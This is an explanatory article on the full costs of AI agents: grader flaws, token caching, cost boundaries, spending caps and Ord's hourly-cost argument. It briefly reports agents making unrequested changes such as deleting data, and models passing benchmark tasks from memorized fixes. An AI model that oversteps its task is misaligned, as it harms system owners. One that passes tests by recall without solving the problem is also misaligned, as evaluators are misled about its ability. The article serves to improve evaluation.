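# Hidden costs in measuring the performance of AI agents

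## What an agent's score counts and what a full account adds

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. Companies use agents to repair software, handle customer requests and keep records, and researchers use benchmarks to compare them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, usually automatic, that marks each task as completed or not. The share of tasks marked as completed is the agent's success rate. Many leaderboards list a price next to it, normally the cost of the model's computing.

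An agent's work costs more than its published price. Somebody has to write the instruction, read the result and fix what is wrong with it. Failed attempts also cost money. An agent may make changes that nobody asked for, and work that looked fine at first may have to be removed months later. These hidden costs are real expenses that the published score and price leave out. Omitting them often makes agents look better than they are, though some omissions make them look worse.

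### One bug, from instruction to grade

An error in Django, a free framework for building websites in the programming language Python, is a convenient example. Django checks new usernames against a pattern that permits letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended with a dollar sign, which in Python matches either the end of a text or the spot just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break. The project's maintainers fixed this by changing two lines in one file, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the true end.

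This bug is now one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a human-checked subset of the benchmark *SWE-bench* (2023). The agent receives the text of the original bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix.

A model cannot open files by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In each round of the loop, as Xu (2026) describes it in *AI Agent Systems*, the system takes in an observation and retrieves any relevant memory, the model proposes an action, a check validates the action, and the system carries it out and updates its memory. For the username bug, one round might search the code for the pattern, another open the file, a third change the two lines and a fourth run some tests. The same model can perform differently in another scaffold, so an evaluation of "an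 agent" is always an evaluation of the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. An attempt is a single run, which ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a budget cap (a limit on tokens, money, steps or time).

The grader applies the agent's change to the faulty code and runs the two sets of tests described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set passed before the change and must still pass, which checks that the repair hasn't broken something else. The agent can't see either set, and it fails the task if any test fails.

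Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. Even a small repair can use a great many tokens, because the scaffold sends the history of the attempt back to the model each round. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that the final answer makes up only a small fraction of a coding agent's tokens. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed 97.00% of the 500 tasks using a scaffold with only a command line. Each task took an average of 1.09 million tokens, $1.29 and 9 minutes 37 seconds.

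Prices are a fairly recent addition to such tables. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues called for evaluations that control for cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded accuracy and cost for each run. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* provided for reporting token cost, token count and running time per task beside each score.

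The Claude Opus 5 row does not include human time. The benchmark requires none, because a Django user had already described the bug and the maintainers had already written the tests that check whether a fix works. A company that gives an agent a new bug has to supply both the description and the tests, and its engineers have to maintain the change afterwards.

### Costs too low, successes too high

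The price per success is the money spent divided by the number of tasks completed. An omission makes the agent look cheaper than it is if it understates the spending or overstates the number of successes.

Leaving out failed attempts can make an agent seem less expensive than it is. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares seven scaffolds and five models on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median completed run. The study computes its main cost figures from completed runs only, because a failed run delivers nothing and so has no finite cost per unit of delivered work. It reports the cost of failure separately, but a reader who relies only on the main figure will underestimate the price. Suppose a success costs $1.00, a failure costs 2.2 times as much, and eight attempts in ten succeed. All ten attempts cost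 $12.40, which is $1.55 per success rather than $1.00.

The number of successes is too high when the grader passes faulty work. SWE-bench runs the test files that the original human repair changed, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) notes that these may not cover everything a new patch can affect. In its example, a patch to the mathematics library SymPy looks like a solution but does not raise an error where it should, as the human repair does. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates how common this problem is in SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same design with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and on 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, their most common verdict was that the tests covered too little. In a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, the figure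 was 4.1%. An incomplete repair could pass on these tasks, but the percentages do not measure how many passing repairs were incomplete.

Memorized fixes can also inflate an agent's score. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of the Django username task, and the model reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. Passing that task is therefore weak evidence that a model can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet.

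A stricter count is based on what people do with the work. An accepted result is work that the person responsible would use as delivered. A lasting result is an accepted result that nobody has undone or corrected within a stated period. One of the three components of Artificial Analysis' index approximates acceptance by grading code on whether a maintainer would merge it into the project, though it uses tests and an AI judge with a rubric in place of the maintainer. It doesn't measure whether the change would still be there six months later.

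### The costs and who pays them

| Cost | What it covers | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and tools | Tokens, fees for searches and other services, the machines on which the agent works | The organisation that runs the agent |
| Extra attempts | Retries, parallel runs that nobody uses, runs that hit the budget cap | The same organisation, or the seller if it charges only for completed work |
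| Briefing and supervision | Writing the instruction, collecting files, answering questions, approving steps | The person who delegates the task, or their employer |
| Review and rework | Reading and testing the output, and repairing it before acceptance | The reviewer or their employer; in open-source projects often a volunteer |
| Side effects | Changes that the task neither asked for nor permitted, such as deleted data or a wrong order | The owner of the affected system, customers, outsiders |
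| Reversals | Undoing a result after acceptance, and the disruption that follows | Whoever maintains the work later, and its users |
| Fixed costs | Integration with existing systems, access controls, staff training, test suites | The organisation that adopts the agent |

The last column explains many of the omissions. Whoever runs a benchmark is billed for tokens but not for a reviewer's time. The cost of extra attempts is easy to misread even though it appears on the invoice. *The Retry Tax* (2026) shows that raising the limit on attempts can complete more tasks at a higher average cost per completed task, because the service also pays for the failed attempts.

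A token count includes almost no information about an agent's side effects. Reading a record and overwriting it may take the same number of tokens, but only overwriting it can destroy data. Liu and Li therefore treat resource use, money and risk as three separate quantities.

### The cost boundary

None of these costs has a definite size until someone states the cost boundary, which is the rule for which costs to count, who bears them and over what period. Health economists set the same kind of boundary when they evaluate treatments. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) gives a checklist of 28 items for a published evaluation, including the alternatives under comparison, the perspective, the time horizon and the date of the prices.

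The result of a cost-effectiveness analysis can depend on whose costs are counted. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* distinguishes the healthcare payer's perspective, which counts only the payer's own spending, from the healthcare sector's, which counts all spending on care, whoever bears it. Patients' time, their travel and the hours of family carers are additional items. A treatment that sends patients home early may therefore look cheap to the insurer even though it places a heavy burden on the family.

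An account of the Django repair could have at least three scopes. A firm that sells the agent might count its own computing and customer support. An employer whose engineer uses the agent would add the engineer's time. An account for the whole project would also include the time that maintainers, some of them unpaid, spend reviewing the pull request (the proposed change, which they merge or decline). It would count the harm to websites, too, if the change were faulty.

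A narrow boundary is legitimate if the publisher states it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated business systems, reports that running its 555 tasks cost $16.12 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $191.00 with Claude Opus 5, which passed five fewer tasks. The paper states in a note that these costs exclude the simulator, which plays the agent's surroundings, and the judge, which grades its work. Excluding them is sensible for a buyer, who would need neither. In the same note, the paper explains that "n/a" in the cost column marks a model that the testers hosted themselves, without a price per token, and does not mean that the run was free.

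The period an account covers matters because errors surface at different speeds. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, exposes some mistakes within milliseconds, but others go unnoticed for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) therefore includes in the cost of verification the time during which an error remains undetected and somebody is liable for it. An account that ends on the day the work is delivered will show no reversals, even if the work is poor.

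### Full cost per lasting result

With the boundary fixed, the whole account reduces to one fraction:

> Full cost per lasting result = (briefing + all attempts + review + rework + expected side-effect cost + expected reversal cost + share of fixed costs) ÷ share of tasks that end in a lasting result

Each item in the brackets is an average over all tasks given to the agent, including those that failed. Briefing includes supervision, and "all attempts" includes computing, tools and retries. An expected cost is the chance of an event multiplied by its average cost. To derive the formula, suppose N tasks cost K in total and yield M lasting results. Each lasting result then costs K/M, which equals (K/N) ÷ (M/N). A failed run has a cost but no output, so its cost per result would be undefined on its own. Using totals avoids this problem because the run adds its cost to K and nothing to M, and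 K/M is defined unless every task failed.

In an invented example, a team gives an agent 100 bugs. For each bug, it spends $6 on briefing, $2 on the agent's attempts, $10 on review and $5 on rework. About once in 500 bugs, the agent causes damage that costs $500, which adds $1 per bug. The team accepts 75 repairs but later has to undo five of them at $40 each, which adds $2 per bug. Setting up the agent cost $2,000, and the team expects to use it on 1,000 bugs, which adds another $2 per bug. The total is $28 per bug. Seventy repairs last, so each lasting repair costs $28 ÷ 0.70 = $40. Dividing only the model bill, $2 per bug for attempts, by the 75 accepted repairs would have given $2.67 per repair.

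The five reversals rightly count on both sides of the division, because undoing them took work and the repairs are gone. In *ACEM*, El-Ramly (2026) similarly counts two expenses when a reviewer rejects an output: the agent's retry, and the human time spent finding the fault and directing the retry. The ACEM model estimates the cost of software projects that use agents by adding up tokens, human involvement and infrastructure. It multiplies the token cost by a revision factor, 1 + r × n, where r is the share of outputs that reviewers or automatic checks reject and n is the average number of retries per rejection. With 30% rejected and 1.5 retries per rejection, the factor is 1.45. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on project data, and it has no separate term for side effects or for reversals after acceptance.

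A full account needs to consistently treat tasks that the agent botches. If a person finishes the task and the result counts as completed, the person's time is recorded as rework. If nobody finishes it, the task counts as a failure.

Review and reversal also depend on each other. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and then chooses how thoroughly to check the result, with each additional degree of checking costing more than the last. The expected cost of redoing work is the chance that the system errs, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the cost of doing the task by hand. With an error rate of 20%, a 50% chance of detection and a $40 redo, that comes to $4 per task. A worker who checks nothing has no review or redo costs, but every error stays in the work. Those errors show up later as reversals and side effects,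 if the account covers a long enough period to include them.

### Two rules for a fair comparison

A full account must include the same kinds of costs for people as for agents. The human baseline, meaning the cost and quality of the same work when people do it, is easy to get wrong. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people charged $24.79 per task on average, while the agent scaffold OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with another, reductions of 96.2% and 90.4%. But a worker's fee covers reading the brief, false starts and the worker's own checking, while the agents' figure covers running the software, and the study notes that people may still need to verify the output. The models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by now, but this mismatch is common. At $60 an hour, 22 minutes of verification would cancel nearly all the savings from the more expensive agent.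 A client would presumably check a person's work as well, though, so that time should be included in the human cost.

Omissions can also make agents look worse than they are, so a full account has to look for hidden costs in human work as well as in agents' work. A baseline that leaves out reviewing, correcting and later reversing human work understates what that work costs. A score may also leave out speed, which matters to a customer who is waiting. The same study found that agents took 88.3% less time on the tasks that both agents and people completed.

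Graders also reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. Such failures overstate the agent's price per success. The 138 were hard cases, so these rates do not carry over to the other 362 tasks.

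A single score can contain errors that raise it and errors that lower it. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's table. OpenAI judged that faults in 82 of the tasks made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If Vals AI used the same tests, Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67 of those 82. OpenAI attributes such passes by earlier models to their having seen the problems during training, including details the tasks leave out.

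## Measuring computing and tool costs

The $1.29 per task that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5 is the sum of many separate charges. Checking such a figure, or estimating the "all attempts" part of the full-cost formula, requires measuring the cost of each attempt.

### Metering one attempt

1. Log every call to the model, with the exact model version, the time and the token counts that the provider returns. Include background calls, such as those that summarise a long history.
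2. Sort the tokens by type. Fresh input is text that the model has to process from scratch. Cached input is the opening part of a prompt that the provider processed recently and kept in storage, so reusing it costs less. Output is the text that the model writes. Reasoning is the part of the output in which the model works on the problem before it answers or acts.
3. Multiply each count by the provider's price for that type on a stated date.
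4. Add fees for tools such as paid searches, the cost of the machines on which the agent works, and calls to any AI grader, if the cost boundary includes them.
5. Record how long the attempt took and whether anybody had to wait for it.

The first three steps give the token cost:

> Token cost of an attempt = sum over all calls of (fresh input × fresh price + cached input × cached price + output × output price)

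Anthropic also charges for writing text to the cache, which adds a fourth term to the cost formula for its models. Reasoning tokens need no separate term if the output count already includes them.

Providers label tokens differently, so it is easy to count some twice. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex's input total includes cached tokens, but Claude Code's basic input count excludes them. Both agents include reasoning tokens in their output counts, but only Codex also lists them separately. They made up 41% of Codex's output.

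Billing rules can also change the result. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) prices its GPT-5.4 runs without the higher rate that OpenAI charges for very long prompts. The paper notes that this probably favours Codex, the rival system, because Codex used longer prompts. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so recording the name may not be enough to identify the model that was tested.

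### Why the final answer costs so little

Input tokens add up quickly because the scaffold resends the history at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. It writes 500 tokens in each of five steps and receives a 3,500-token tool result after each of the first four. The scaffold adds both to the history, so each prompt is 4,000 tokens longer than the one before. The table uses the GPT-5.5 prices that Zhu and colleagues collected in June 2026: $5 per million fresh input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

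| Step | Repeated input | New input | Output | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 | $0.065 | $0.065 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 500 | $0.085 | $0.040 |
| 3 | 14,000 | 4,000 | 500 | $0.105 | $0.042 |
| 4 | 18,000 | 4,000 | 500 | $0.125 | $0.044 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 4,000 | 500 | $0.145 | $0.046 |
| Total | 64,000 | 26,000 | 2,500 | $0.525 | $0.237 |

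The model reads 90,000 tokens to write 2,500. The final answer, its fifth message, costs 1.5 cents, or about 6% of the bill with caching.

Rereading makes up an even larger share of longer attempts, because total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under the same assumptions, a 50-step attempt takes 5.4 million input tokens, 60 times as many as the five-step attempt. It costs $4.38 with caching and $27.75 without. Cached input accounts for 59% of the $4.38, and the final answer for about 0.3%.

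Real sessions follow the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues attribute 59.5% of their developers' costs to cached input, 29.2% to fresh input and cache writes, and 11.2% to output. The close match with the invented example is partly luck, since the share depends on prices and on the length of the attempt. In the median step, the model read about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 fresh ones, and wrote 214. The sessions come from the researchers' own daily work, so other users' shares may differ.

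*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks into five phases, from setup to final checks. Cached input was the largest expense in every phase.

A cost estimate that ignores caching can therefore be far too high. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company's use of Claude Code, 99.3% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the bill by 88.6%. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) gives each cost with and without the caching discount, using prices from 21 October 2026. Its agent's cost is eleven times as high without the discount, and according to the paper, the literature usually reports the higher figure.

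### How caching affects comparisons

With caching, using fewer tokens can cost more money. The discount applies only to the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so if a scaffold deletes an old tool result to shorten the history, the provider must process everything after it again. Suppose the history contains 200,000 cached tokens and the scaffold removes the first 20,000. At the prices above, the next step costs $0.90 for the history instead of $0.10. Each later step saves $0.01, so recovering the extra $0.80 takes another 80 steps. Without any cache discount, the deletion would save $0.10 at every step.

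In experiments with more than 20,000 runs, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026, *Context Has a Price*) found that removing old tool results saved 19–36% when cached input cost as much as fresh input, but raised costs by 38–116% when cached input cost a tenth as much. The agent's behaviour can also cancel the saving. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to reread the removed material. If a method shortens histories by summarising them, a fair test also has to count the calls that write the summaries, as *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) does.

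Benchmark runs may save more money through caching than everyday work does. Providers delete cached text after a while, so a person who stops to read or think may return to an empty cache. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses began after pauses of about five minutes, and that almost every step missed the cache after an hour. They estimate that misses after human pauses accounted for at most 12.8% of costs for the developers in their study. An agent that works through a benchmark without interruption avoids this expense. Simultaneous benchmark runs can also share a cache, which Yang and colleagues found distorts cost comparisons. Evaluators can limit this distortion by pricing the opening prompt of every attempt as uncached input.

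### Tools, machines, graders and waiting

A tool call costs more than the tool's fee. As Liu and Li point out, the scaffold also has to describe the tool to the model and insert the result into the history, which adds tokens. In the 50-step example, the first tool result costs 1.75 cents the first time the model reads it and another 8.4 cents over later rereadings. The model bill already includes these tokens, so the ledger should add only the tool's fee.

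Machine time depends mostly on a few slow operations. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, 4% of tool calls took more than a minute, and these accounted for 85% of total tool time. The cost can be substantial if the work needs specialised hardware. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through MLE-Bench, in which an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions, at about $5,500 with the older model o1-preview, including $2,700 to rent the processors.

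Grading can cost more than the work being graded. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and an AI judge checks their work against thousands of criteria. According to Hugging Face, one attempt at a paper with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 in model fees. Grading cost $66 per paper with the small model o3-mini as the judge, but would have cost about $830 with o1. A company that uses its own AI checker should count that cost too.

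Waiting for an agent costs very little if the person waiting can work on something else. The average request in Zhu and colleagues' data took 4.3 minutes and cost $1.01 in tokens. If a developer who costs $60 an hour did nothing but wait, the wait would cost $4.30, more than four times the token bill. Durations from large test runs are also unreliable, because providers slow down customers who send many requests at once. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* leaves out waiting time for this reason.

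### What large comparisons found

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one team measured the costs of many agents in the same way. The team made 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The total cost was about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per attempt, at prices from 24 September 2025.

Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. For each benchmark, the team drew a frontier through the models that gave the best accuracy for their cost. On average, less than a third of the models were on it, and the most expensive run was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on the frontier for seven. A model on the frontier may still be too inaccurate for a given job, since a very cheap model can qualify with a low score.

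The team also ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. The higher level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The team ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the small differences. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Measuring how scores rise with the budget is a separate task that requires testing each agent at several spending levels.

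The scaffold also affects cost, though its effect is hard to isolate. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 completed 42% for $171. The paper presents this ninefold difference in cost as an effect of scaffolds, but the two agents also used different models.

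Hugging Face reports that Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, found an even wider gap, a 33-fold cost spread on identical tasks. Hugging Face takes this as evidence that the scaffold is a major driver of cost. The ratio between the cheapest and most expensive configurations depends heavily on which ones the testers include, and it does not show how well the cheapest one worked. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a study that held the model, the software feature and the review standard constant and found only about a 2.5-fold spread between scaffolds.

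Costs on one kind of task are a poor guide to costs on another. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs of newer models in the OpenHands scaffold as of June 2026. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5 and $760 with GPT-5.5. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, Claude 5 cost $1,305 and GPT-5.5 cost $122.

### Subscriptions, price changes and unattended jobs

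Many people pay a flat monthly fee instead of a price per token. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on 10 June 2026 that it had bought one of each paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and "randomly ran long horizon coding tasks until we exhausted the weekly limit." It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost at metered prices. According to the technology site tbreak, SemiAnalysis estimated about $8,000 for Anthropic's $200 plan and $14,000 for OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis wrote that people widely believed a $200 plan was worth at most about $2,000 a month.

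Few subscribers use that much. Simon Willison, a programmer who calls himself a moderately heavy user, reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that he paid $200 for two plans and used tokens worth $2,180 in 30 days. Counting only the subscription fee can thus make an agent look about ten times cheaper than it would be at metered prices, which Willison says enterprise customers now pay.

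The metered price also differs from the provider's own cost. In a thread reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur, SemiAnalysis assumes that 75% of the metered price is gross margin. On that assumption, a fully used $200 plan costs Anthropic about $2,000 a month to serve and OpenAI about $3,500. The fee would cover the cost of serving the average subscriber only if that subscriber used less than about 10% of Anthropic's limit or 6% of OpenAI's.

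Prices also change after publication. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, so a table with the original price soon made it look five times as expensive as it was. Rankings can also depend on whether evaluators measure dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when the team measured cost in dollars, but for three when it counted tokens.

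Another problem is that overspending can go unnoticed. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Amazon had spent $1.8 million on a project that used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. According to TechSpot's account of that report, the spending was 860% over budget, the problem went unnoticed for five months, and the system failed. These figures imply an original budget of about $190,000. At a steady rate of about $12,000 a day, the project would have spent that in about 16 days, so a weekly check could have caught the problem early.

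TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* describes two smaller overruns at Amazon, of $541,000 and $134,000. The company's engineers are now building automatic spending limits, according to TNW's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*. The chief executive of Maxio, a smaller software company, told Fortune (2026) that his agent had run up a bill of about $1,000 in one weekend.

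These cases show that large overruns happen, but not how often. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal them, because a budget cap usually ends an attempt before it becomes very expensive. An agent's own estimate can't replace a cap. When Bai and colleagues had eight models predict their own token use on coding tasks, all of them systematically underestimated it.

### Which price to use

| Question | Suitable price |
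|---|---|
| What will the agent cost our organisation? | The organisation's contract price, with the cache discounts it receives in normal use |
| What would one more task cost under our subscription? | Nothing extra up to the usage limit, then the price of additional use |
| Which of two agents is cheaper for a new customer? | Metered prices on the same date, with caching for both |
| Do agents use computing more efficiently than last year? | Token counts by type, with one price table for both years |
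| Could we still afford the agent without a cheap subscription? | The metered price of the tokens we use now |
| What does the agent cost its provider? | The provider's serving cost, which outsiders can only estimate |

A subscription's cost per task is the fee divided by the number of tasks the user actually gives the agent. A $200 monthly fee works out to $2 per task for someone who delegates 100 tasks a month and $20 for someone who delegates ten. If metered tokens cost $4 per task, the subscription is cheaper for the first person and paying by the token is cheaper for the second.

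## Reading a score against the money spent

An agent's success rate depends partly on how much the tester lets it spend. With a larger budget, the agent can try a second approach, run more tests or fix a mistake that would otherwise have ended the attempt. A published score therefore measures performance at only one level of spending, and two agents can change rank when the budget changes.

### Three ways to read the curve

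The table shows invented results for two agents and a person working on the same tasks. Each figure is the share of tasks completed when spending on each task is capped at the stated amount. For the person, the money spent is wages.

| Most that may go on one task | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| $4 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| $16 | 55% | 60% | 40% |
| $64 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
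| $256 | 55% | 75% | 90% |

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has classified ways to summarise such curves. Three of them are enough for most comparisons.

Score at fixed spending compares agents under the same spending cap. At $1 per task, Agent A leads Agent B by 40% to 20%, but at $16, Agent B leads by 60% to 55%. Most benchmarks report this kind of score, and METR considers it adequate if performance levels off at a fairly low cost. If scores are still rising with spending, the choice of cap can determine which agent scores higher.

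Spending at fixed score is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen target score. For a target of 40%, Agent A needs $1 and Agent B needs $4. For a target of 60%, Agent B needs $16, and Agent A has no figure because it never reaches that score. This measure is useful for tracking how fast a given level of performance is getting cheaper, but it misses new abilities that earlier agents lacked at any price.

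An agent's cost relative to a person is the agent's budget divided by the budget the person needs to reach the same score. The person needs $16 to complete 40% of the tasks, while Agent A needs a sixteenth of that and Agent B a quarter. At 70%, Agent B costs as much as the person. METR inverts the ratio, which gives Agent A a value of 16 at the 40% level. The ratio remains usable even when an agent beats people at every budget.

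The dollar amounts in the table are caps, so the average bill will be lower. An easy task might use only ten cents of its cap. The cost per success also depends on how many attempts fail, so it has to be calculated separately.

### What larger budgets buy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured several of these curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, all with the same scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and in five of them it was told after every submission whether the answer was right. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

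| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual cap in published tests (tokens) | Cap in AISI's test (tokens) | Average gain above the usual cap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
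| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Where published caps span a range, the last column starts from the highest cap, which is why the software gains look so small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens would miss that improvement, but raising the cap on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million would add almost nothing.

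On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks this is because extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold or the AI grader may have hidden some improvement.

The effect was larger in cybersecurity. AISI reused earlier results from 71 tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a security flaw. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also calculated time horizons, which measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of success on tasks of roughly 2 hours. With a cap of 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks of 14 hours.

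Low token caps reduce scores most on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. They can also make progress look slower than it is. For models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's cyber horizons was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens than with a cap of 2.5 million.

These larger budgets can still be cheap compared with human work. The 50-step attempt priced earlier cost about $0.81 per million tokens with caching. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 and 50 million about $40, while 14 hours of human work at $60 an hour would cost $840.

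The scoring rule favours the agents, though. McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any submission in an attempt was correct, even when the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. In the attempts without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The cyber agents always learned whether they had succeeded. A company with a good test suite can give its agent similar feedback. Without one, somebody has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, and the cost of that person's time should be counted.

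A seller who advertises Agent B's 75% without mentioning the $256 cap makes the agent look better than it is, since a buyer may assume that the score comes at an ordinary price. A tester who gives the same agent $1 and publishes 20% understates what it can do. Anyone who reports a score should therefore state the cap and, if possible, the results at several lower caps. If the score is still rising at the highest cap, that score is only a lower limit on what the agent can do.

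### Ord's argument about hourly costs

Longer horizons may be less impressive if they cost disproportionately more. AISI's higher cap raised the horizon sevenfold but allowed 20 times as many tokens, so the allowance per hour of human work rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord had asked whether ever larger spending on each task explained part of the growth in METR's time horizons, which were doubling every few months.

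Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a human would take, so an agent that needs $20 for a task at its 2-hour horizon costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord could not answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the cost allowed per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the line with the lowest hourly cost that still touches the model's curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Ord also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by only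 1%.

The chart lists a human software engineer at $120 an hour. At their sweet spots, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on 2-hour tasks, which implies a budget per task of about $10 and $240 respectively. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points.

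Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to lag further and further behind METR's trend. The analysis covers few models and does not plot hourly cost against release date. Ord also warns that METR apparently based its cost estimates for the newer OpenAI models on o1, an expensive predecessor, so its estimates may be several times too high.

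### The reply, and a test of the disagreement

Part of the dispute is about what should count as rising cost. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons an agent's bill may grow. The agent may do a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more, or it may spend a larger fraction of what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second makes agents less competitive. The post illustrates this distinction with made-up data. It also suggests that most progress in 2025 probably came without an increase in that fraction.

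A reply to Ord tested this with METR's public data on individual attempts. For each model, it took the successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, and divided the cost of each attempt by what a person would cost on the same task. The typical ratio for recent leading models was about 3%, with no upward trend from one generation to the next.

The two methods differ so much because Ord divides a cap by a horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimate the horizon by fitting a curve through an agent's results on tasks of every length:

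> Chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

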